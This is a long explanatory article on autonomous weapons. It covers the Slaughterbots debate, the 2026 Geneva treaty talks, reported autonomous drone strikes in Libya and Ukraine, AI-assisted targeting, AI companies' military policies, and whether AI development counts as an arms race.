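Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told NPR that individuals, criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones. If so, a treaty between governments may not stop the people who worry Hehir most. Supporters of a ban can accept that it won't stop amateurs and still hope that it will keep factories from producing these weapons by the million. Chemical weapons offer a partial precedent, since some governments have used them despite a ban, but they aren't sold on an open market. Compliance would be harder to verify for drones,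 because a software update could turn a legal drone into an illegal one. The United States also considers it premature to say that autonomous weapons make conflict more likely. In its view, a state that loses an uncrewed machine feels less pressure to retaliate than one that loses soldiers.

### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

The best-known popular version of the case is *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes that the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell released in November 2017. In it, an executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge, and boasts that $25 million worth of them could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end to say that the film shows the result of combining and miniaturising existing technologies. The film drew more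 than two million views on YouTube, and its makers showed it to diplomats in Geneva the month it was released.

Russell wanted his film Slaughterbots to replace the Terminator in people's minds with something more realistic. The film contains no superintelligence and no rebellion, and every drone does what its owner wants. It therefore tells only the killer-robots part of the dystopian story, with people as the villains.

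Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that governments were already learning to jam, net and shoot down small drones. He wrote that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film *Slaughterbots*. He also argued that a ban wouldn't stop terrorists from making crude versions, and might not even cover the weapons in the film, because they select their targets quite precisely.

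The definitions lend some support to that last point. If a drone carries one victim's photograph, a person has chosen its target, though it is debatable whether the photograph counts as a choice of target or only as a parameter. A drone that looks for anyone in a certain uniform is clearly selecting its own targets.

In January 2018 Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch as many as they could afford. They said Scharre's view of bans did not match the historical record, and thought it was wishful to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

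Several of the film's technical assumptions have since come true. Cheap electronics can match faces, and factories make small armed drones in enormous numbers. In 2018 a Swiss government centre detonated a three-gram charge against a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. But the film also assumes that thousands of tiny drones can coordinate, search buildings and find particular people on one battery, and no army is known to have fielded anything like that. Scharre was right about countermeasures, and soldiers in Ukraine now hang nets over roads. Even so, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said drones accounted for most of a year's casualties there, as Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. People pilot most of those drones.

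Tegmark said in November 2026 that "slaughterbots are already here", according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The claim is defensible if "slaughterbots" means any drone that picks its own targets, but misleading if it means the swarms in the film. Activists themselves describe select uses of such drones in war rather than a widespread rollout, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

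### From the campaign's start to Geneva in 2026

Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban, and the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons. Diplomats began discussing the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

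States created the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2018 they extended its work with "no clear objective", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018). In 2021 the United States rejected a binding agreement and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, AFP reported in *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). That year's review conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Stop Killer Robots called this phrase ambiguous, and it was used again in 2026.

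In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The next month 164 states supported the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject (Stop Killer Robots, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, 2023). The General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can veto its resolutions, but they are not binding.

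The expert group finished its work in early September 2026 with a report that every member accepted. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed its description of the weapons, its statement that complying with international law takes human judgment and control, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia and the United States had insisted on cuts. The cuts removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability and traceability, and narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

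The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights. The dispute was about the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that many delegations see the EU as hypocritical for speaking strongly about Ukraine but saying little about Gaza. Delegates never formally adopted an agenda and talked informally all week.

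*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. A clear majority had earlier backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two on Saturday morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. States adopted this weaker version, which set a 2028 deadline for the work but left the instrument's legal force undecided. Løvold writes for a newsletter whose publisher campaigns for a treaty, and relies on corridor talk for some of Russia's objections, but Rauf gives the same account of the wording.

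### What the governments want

The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued, in a working paper that Edwards quotes, that states can adopt and update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also said no one had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions.

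Russia also holds that existing humanitarian law is enough, ThePrint reported in March 2026. In papers to the expert group, it has defined LAWS as fully autonomous unmanned systems other than munitions, which would exclude the Harpy. Its delegation reportedly told others in Geneva that it had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Israel has argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy in weapons can have humanitarian advantages. All three governments can point out that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and much of the December 2025 draft repeats that law. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would go further, but the draft did not include it.

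Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. Brazil's delegate told the conference that these were not "weapons of the future" and that governments were late in regulating them. Several other governments took positions in between. France called for a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). Turkey accepted September's report on the understanding that it would not be a step towards a binding treaty or require constant human control over a weapon.

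### Agreement or collapse

*UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), in The Brussels Times, reported that diplomats had succeeded, while the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reported a collapse. Both were accurate, because the attempt to open negotiations on a binding treaty collapsed and the 128 states then agreed on a weaker task. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half full or half empty. States had gained a deadline and the promise of an instrument of some kind since September, but had failed to meet Guterres's goal of a treaty by 2026.

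Reports of how many countries want a treaty also conflict, mostly because they count different kinds of support:

| States | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 164 in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 | General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons |
| 130 | A binding instrument in principle, by the campaign's count |
| About 100 | Binding rules at the November conference, according to press reports |
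| 76, including 70 CCW members | Moving to negotiations, as of September 2026 |
| 7 | The proposal to negotiate a treaty within a year |

The votes in the top row are the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because the 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and the United States welcomed it. The campaign's 130 must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 members. The figure of about 100 is rounded. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) gives "around 100", The Brussels Times "nearly 100" and the Guardian "more than 100". The 76 made the most specific commitment of the larger groups of states, and their number is growing. In September 2025, only 42 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

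Seventy members may be enough to start negotiations without Russia's consent. Stop Killer Robots points out that a majority of members, currently 65, can call a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Russia, the United States and Israel never joined that treaty, and they could stay out of this one too.

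## What autonomous weapons have done in war

News outlets have announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon several times since 2021. For such a report to be right, no person can have chosen the target, and the attack must have killed somebody. The evidence on these two points varies a good deal across the four main cases, all of which involve small drones:

| Case | Evidence that no person chose the target | Evidence that the drone killed |
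|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | It could attack without a radio link, but nothing shows that it did | No death linked to it |
| Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, 2024 | The drone maker's word | The maker's account of what other drones saw later |
| Russia's V2U, 2025 | Wreckage with no means of communication | Civilian casualties, but no well-documented attack |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 2026 | Wreckage and code that Ukrainians examined | Three identified victims |

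### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. According to the panel, its users had programmed it to attack without a data link.

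*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the ICRC, reproduces these paragraphs with an article from The Verge in which specialists disagree about them. The panel lists the Kargu-2 as one of several weapons that may have carried out the attacks, and the same offensive also used rockets and heavy guns. The panel doesn't attribute any death to a Kargu-2. The Verge took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's soldiers, but in the original paragraph it refers to losses of Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems.

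Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, thought the panel strongly implied that machine learning had played a part. He added that a Kargu-2 looks the same from the ground whether or not someone is steering it. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) acknowledged that nobody knew whether the attack had killed any soldiers.

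### Chasiv Yar, 2024

The Ukrainian case has a named source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes the drones. In June 2026 he told New Scientist that two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode", searching for targets with no video feed or other link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the reported losses included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

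Nobody has confirmed this, although Futurism called it the "first confirmed death" from a fully autonomous weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not done so and probably won't, since Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The quadcopters sent back no pictures, and although the later flight found bodies and a wrecked truck, it could not show what had hit them. Many other weapons were in use in Chasiv Yar, which was heavily contested.

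Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in saying that his product works, but he described something that Ukraine's rules forbid, which would be odd to invent at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. His company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took the episode as a sign that drones fight better with people in the loop.

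### Russia's V2U

The evidence about Russian drones is better, because Ukraine has the wreckage. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a small attack drone called the V2U. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for a mobile-phone network. Those intercepted that October and November had no modem or other external link, but they did have an Nvidia computer that could run image-recognition software. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

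Bondar also recounts that in May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly detected vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and struck together. If no operator was involved, this would be the most alarming case on record. But V2Us still carried modems a month or two later, so somebody may have been directing them. Bondar explains that V2Us fly in groups by recognising markings painted on one another's wings, but acknowledges inferring this from pictures.

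### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In August the New York Times reported that Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators had judged the drone, a Molniya, to be fully autonomous. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out their reasons. The half-dozen drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, and none sent a radio signal. They carried Nvidia computers that held pictures of the terrain. One computer was unencrypted, and the experts said its code showed which kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise.

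The missing antenna makes a pilot very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the drone chose its target, since a cruise missile can also fly to a fixed point without a pilot. The claim that it did therefore depends heavily on the code, which outsiders have not been able to check. Reporters photographed computers in two other wrecks from the attack, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

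How much of the attack was autonomous is also debatable. Investigators believe an operator sent the drone to that petrol station and left it to select a propane tank there. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tank. In September, the chair of the UN expert group said a weapon is autonomous if it selects what to attack within a category of targets. Someone who singles out one petrol station has arguably made most of that selection. "Fully autonomous" therefore describes the last stretch of the flight better than the whole attack, and whoever chose a petrol station in a city bears much of the blame for the deaths.

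Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts thought the deaths, in Zaporizhzhia, were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. But Bondar had written in April that the V2U drone had caused civilian casualties, so Zaporizhzhia may be only the best-documented case, not the first.

### How such a drone finds its target

Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on interviews with more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, describes the parts of such a system. Put together, they work like this:

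1. **Preparation.** Developers train an image recogniser on labelled footage and shrink it to fit a small onboard computer. The crew loads a route and pictures of the ground.
2. **Navigation.** The drone's camera films the ground, and software works out its position by matching the view to the stored pictures. It doesn't need GPS.
3. **Recognition.** The recogniser marks objects in the picture and scores how closely each one matches something in its training, such as a tank.
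4. **Lock.** When a score passes a preset threshold, the software fixes on that object and follows it from one frame to the next.
5. **Final approach.** The software steers to keep the object in view until the drone hits it.

With terminal guidance, which ordinary Molniyas use, a pilot recognises the target and starts the lock. Bondar explains that the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. The attack continues even if the radio link fails.

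The hardware for either kind of drone is cheap. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes how Ukrainian engineers add AI functions to ordinary drones by attaching a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip. One Ukrainian company sells a navigation module for $50 to $100.

### Why jamming rewards autonomy

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video. Both armies jam the radio signals that carry the video and the pilot's commands. A drone that loses its signal just before impact usually crashes. AI guidance typically takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025), so the drone no longer needs the signal over that stretch.

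CSIS's March 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment, and a drone can count as reaching its target if it lands within a reasonable distance. Commanders would still want autonomous navigation even if the true gain were half as large.

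Armies can also beat jamming by steering a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control. But the cable's weight reduces the explosives and batteries the drone can carry. Autonomy could also help an army short of soldiers. A National Guard drone developer who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once. Russian units hunt drone pilots at the front, and autonomy could let those pilots work farther back.

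Russia took the radio out of later V2U drones, which left the enemy no control signal to jam. Without a radio, nobody can call off an attack after launch, even if a bus drives into view. This loss of human control is largely a side effect of making the drones hard to jam.

### Snow, fresh paint and missed tanks

Image-recognition software works best on scenes that resemble its training pictures. Euromaidan Press' sources warned that snow could confuse a system trained without it. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that after Ukraine's Spiderweb drone raid on Russian airbases, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and placed tyres on them to confuse such software. Distant targets are also hard to recognise because they may be only a few pixels wide. Better cameras help, but they are expensive to put on a drone that can be used only once.

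CSIS reported in 2025 that AI could see through camouflage and decoys that fool people. But an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones trained on footage of Russian tanks still missed many things that pilots could see. Both may be right about different systems, though the officer was describing field tests and had no product to sell.

Mistaking a civilian for a soldier is worse than missing a tank. Kallenborn pointed out that a weapon that uses image recognition might mistake a child walking down the street for a soldier, whereas older loitering munitions homed in on radar signals, which a child doesn't give off.

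A seemingly accurate recogniser can also make many mistakes when real targets are rare. Suppose it scans 1,000 vehicles, 40 of them enemy tanks. It spots 80% of the tanks, or 32, and mistakes 5% of the other 960 vehicles for tanks, or 48. Of its 80 locks, 48 will be wrong. A pilot who checked each lock could reject most of the mistakes, but a drone without a radio would attack without that check. Raising the threshold for locking on would spare more of the other vehicles but let more tanks escape.

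### What most units used in 2026

In March 2025, CSIS found no autonomous systems on the Ukrainian battlefield. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In an interview with Nover for the news site GZERO, Bondar said soldiers used to tell her, "Come on, we're so far from real killer robots". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reached a similar conclusion in June 2025.

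By 2026 partial autonomy was common, at least on the Russian side. Bondar reports that all mass-produced Molniyas now come with basic AI functions, and that Russia launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025 alone. Another National Guard programmer, "Jack", said units had "auto tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance, and vision-based locking". A person still picks the target in nearly all of these uses.

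Despite the headline of Euromaidan Press' article, Walrus says in it that both sides "already have this capability" to field more autonomous drones but do not use it widely. In March, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described one such drone, their Bumblebee, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped"). The Bumblebee, from a company owned by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can lock on to a target and strike it with or without a pilot. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine has also run tests in occupied Crimea of drones that select their own targets. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

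Manufacturers claim far more than the evidence supports. The Russian company Kronshtadt promised in 2021 that one large drone would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones, but Bondar found no sign that it had fielded such a swarm. Another Russian company, ZALA, said its Lancet drones had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way to the target.

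### Unmanned does not mean autonomous

In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russians had surrendered without a Ukrainian soldier present. An unmanned vehicle has nobody on board but may still be operated by a person. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) compares the operation with a December 2024 attack near the village of Lyptsi that used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People operated the robots at Lyptsi by remote control.

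Even people who follow the war closely confuse the two words. *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, an opinion article in Arab News, called a similar assault by Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade "fully autonomous", although it relied on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are named for the view their pilot sees. By Zelensky's count, Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. That figure shows how far Ukraine has gone in replacing soldiers at the front with machines, but not how many of those machines chose a target.

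### When software proposes and an officer approves

Decision-support systems may have affected many more lives than autonomous weapons have. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on accounts from six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

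One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through the whole list in about 206 hours. If the error rate held throughout, about 3,700 of the people on the list would not have belonged there. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the software. But the two accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require a careful check that tired or hurried officers don't carry out.

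The United States used AI-assisted targeting in its 2026 war with Iran. According to Small Wars Journal, software may help detect, identify and rank targets in current American practice, while a person keeps authority over the decision to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions.

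Officers could use the time that faster software saves to check each proposal more thoroughly or to strike more targets. Even if a rule required a person to approve each strike, an investigator trying to tell which they did would need to know how long officers spent on each proposal, what evidence they saw and how many proposals they rejected.

### What AI companies allow

Several AI companies have relaxed their rules on military work. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons.

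Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department but ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for either use Anthropic had ruled out, but that a supplier should not set limits on military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, but accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed for national defence.

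In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and said this also kept its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control.

The department's argument about authority had merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. But Amodei's argument was about the model's reliability, which the law does not improve. A company that knows its product will misidentify people has good reason not to sell it to identify them.

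The dispute has little bearing on drones like those at Zaporizhzhia, because Claude is a large language model and the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a small image recogniser that anyone can download. Anthropic's restrictions matter more for the software that helps officers choose targets. The drones' chips are also hard to control. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems and traced more than half to companies headquartered in the United States. Nvidia does not sell its minicomputers in Russia, but Russian buyers can get them through resellers.

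### How much of the killer-robot claim is true

Armies now very probably use machines that can pick a target and attack it without a pilot. Such machines have likely killed people, though this is less certain. Small attack drones are also cheap, with the first Molniyas reportedly costing about $300 each.

Autonomous weapons have been used on a smaller scale than the popular picture suggests. People still choose the targets of most drones in Ukraine, and swarms like those in the film *Slaughterbots* remain fiction. No government has announced that machines may decide whom to kill. Ukraine forbids it on paper, although officials have talked to manufacturers about loosening the rule. The recorded failures involved crude equipment, such as a drone that could not fly round a building. None involved a machine that developed its own aims and turned on its own side.

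Autonomous weapons may soon be used on a larger scale. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones was plausible within a few years. Walrus expected use to grow within 18 months. Both forecasts assume that recognition software will keep improving, which seems quite likely, and that commanders will trust it near their own troops, which is harder to predict while the software still misses tanks.

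## Whether AI development is an arms race

People use the term "arms race" for Russian and Ukrainian engineers building drones to defeat each other's jamming, American and Chinese officials quarrelling over computer chips, and technology companies trying to outspend one another on data centres. The term fits the drones best. American and Chinese military AI meets only part of the usual definition. The companies spend by far the most, but they are not states and most of what they build is not for war.

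### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is a military build-up in which rival states each respond to the other's weapons. The classic example is the naval race before the First World War, in which Germany enlarged its fleet and Britain responded by building more and better battleships.

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace set out a measurable test for an arms race. As Scharre (2021) explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the test requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of at least two nations. The growth must come from the military rivalry itself, not from unrelated domestic pressures. The nations' foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable.

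Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. At 5% a budget doubles in about 14 years, and at 20% in less than four.

Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most expect an arms race to involve an unusually fast increase in spending or forces. Buying a new technology is not enough, even with a particular rival in mind, because armed forces modernise all the time.

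### The security dilemma

States can make one another less safe without an arms race. In 1978 Robert Jervis described this as the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Suppose neither of two neighbouring countries wants a war, but one automates its air defences so that they react faster. The other can't be sure the software will be used only for defence, since much of it would also help an attacker find targets. The second country then automates too, leaving both with less time to work out whether an alarm is false.

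Charles Glaser, another scholar of international relations, pointed out that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, because it may deter the rival from attacking. But if the rival responds with a matching build-up, both may have spent a great deal for no advantage, or made a future war more destructive. Glaser also argued that arming is sometimes the rational choice even when a rival will arm in return, so a government that recognises a security dilemma still has to decide how to respond to it.

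Scharre thinks this concept describes military AI better than "arms race" does, and he worries most about speed. If machines decide faster than people, each side has a reason to remove people from more decisions. Fighting could then move too quickly for political leaders to limit or end it. Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity" of this kind, and some American scholars about "hyperwar".

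Scharre accepts "arms race in speed" as a description, but in the sense biologists use, where predators and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gains a lasting advantage. Financial markets have already had a milder version of such a race. Programs that trade within milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on an equivalent among themselves.

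### Technology races and commercial competition

A technology race is a competition to develop a technology first. It need not be military or between states. Scharre compares AI to electricity rather than to a missile or a tank because AI has uses in almost every industry. He expects the largest national advantages to come from civilian uses.

He supports this with the example of the Industrial Revolution. Britain and Germany industrialised early, and both more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by only 7%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. People who deny that AI is an arms race may therefore still think the stakes are high, because a country could lose a great deal of power by coming late to a technology that nobody designed as a weapon.

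Companies compete for customers and investors. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of their success. Rival companies can all grow rich if the market expands, whereas only one of two rival states can have military superiority over the other.

### How the phrase spread

Early warnings of an AI arms race were about weapons. In 2014 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro said a race in autonomous weapons was already taking place. A 2015 open letter against such weapons, signed by researchers, called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with them. In 2016 Edward Geist argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was too late to stop the AI arms race and that governments should manage it instead.

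In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "ruler of the world". He also said that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, but few people quote that part. Three days later Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

American officials initially disagreed about whether the race had begun. Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". By 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, was warning about a "digital arms race with China". Andrew Yang, a presidential candidate, had said in a 2019 Democratic debate that the United States was potentially losing the AI arms race to China. Pascal and Hwang objected to that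 language in Foreign Policy (2019). Heather Roff wrote that it "misrepresents the competition going on among countries", and Scharre quoted her approvingly two years later.

The scholars' objections did little to change how politicians talked. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which compared the contest to the space race, a comparison that suits a technology race better than an arms race. President Trump declared the same month that America had started the AI race and would win it, according to Fortune's commentary *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. The commentary criticises both such talk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who emphasises safety at home but argues for export controls so that the United States wins.

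Other American politicians use the race to argue for haste. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Vice President Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with rules. Ten years earlier, the signatories of the 2015 letter had used the phrase "arms race" to argue for restraint.

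### Three contests compared

| Test | US and Chinese military AI | Russian and Ukrainian drones | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rivals states? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are they roughly comparable? | Arguably | In drones, yes | The leaders are |
| Is the purpose military? | Yes, though most AI in both countries is civilian | Yes | Mostly not |
| Is spending growing abnormally fast? | Not on the available estimates | Yes, but because of a war | Yes, but not on arms |
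| Does each respond to the other? | In plans, though this is harder to show for particular weapons | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China are rivals whose defence policies depend heavily on each other, and Scharre accepts that their capabilities are arguably comparable. He thinks their spending falls short of Wallace's test for an arms race. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1%. Even if the Pentagon doubled its AI spending from that level, its total budget would rise by only about 1%, far less than the 10% a year that Wallace associated with an arms race.

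Less is known about China. In 2021 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old, and the American ones are crude, because nobody can count AI systems the way inspectors count ships or ballistic missiles. Much military AI is bought as part of something larger, such as an aircraft or a command system.

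Another weakness of the spending test is that Wallace wrote it with expensive hardware in mind, but the AI modules in small drones are cheap. Software could change the military balance well before it had much effect on a defence budget. The United States and China would come closer to being in an arms race under a definition without a spending threshold, because planners in each country watch the other. When Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, he was concerned about China's military use of the technology. Chinese officers have said they want to use commercial AI to narrow the gap with the world's most advanced armed forces.

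Scharre told Rodriguez that the two countries are in an "adoption competition", in which the winner will be the military whose organisational culture can best absorb the technology. This seems right for now, but "arms race" would be the correct term if both governments started buying autonomous weapons at Wallace's rates, each in response to the other's purchases.

The drone war between Russia and Ukraine shows most clearly how one side's weapons prompt the other to develop new ones. Jamming, for example, led engineers on both sides to make drones that depend less on radio. Both countries' military spending has also risen abnormally fast since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

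Scholars study arms races partly to find out whether they lead to war, so they usually apply the term to peacetime build-ups. But Russia and Ukraine are already at war, and would be spending heavily on weapons even if neither had invented anything new. AI was also a small part of the contest at first, since few of the drones Ukraine built in 2024 used it. The two countries are certainly in a drone race, and AI is becoming more important to it.

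AI companies respond to one another quickly, and their spending would easily pass Wallace's test if they were states buying weapons. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI.

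That figure does not separate civilian from military use, but known military contracts are small by comparison. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud-computing work worth up to $9 billion, or 0.3% of $3 trillion. There are other contracts, and armed forces can use the same data centres as civilians, so the exact military share is unknown. But military work would have to be worth more than 30 times that contract to make up a tenth of the total.

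CEPA goes a little too far in saying that the leading companies are not building weapons, since some of them supply software that helps officers choose targets. But selling to an army doesn't turn a company's competition with its rivals into an arms race, because companies like Anthropic and OpenAI do not arm themselves against each other.

### Chips, models and who is ahead

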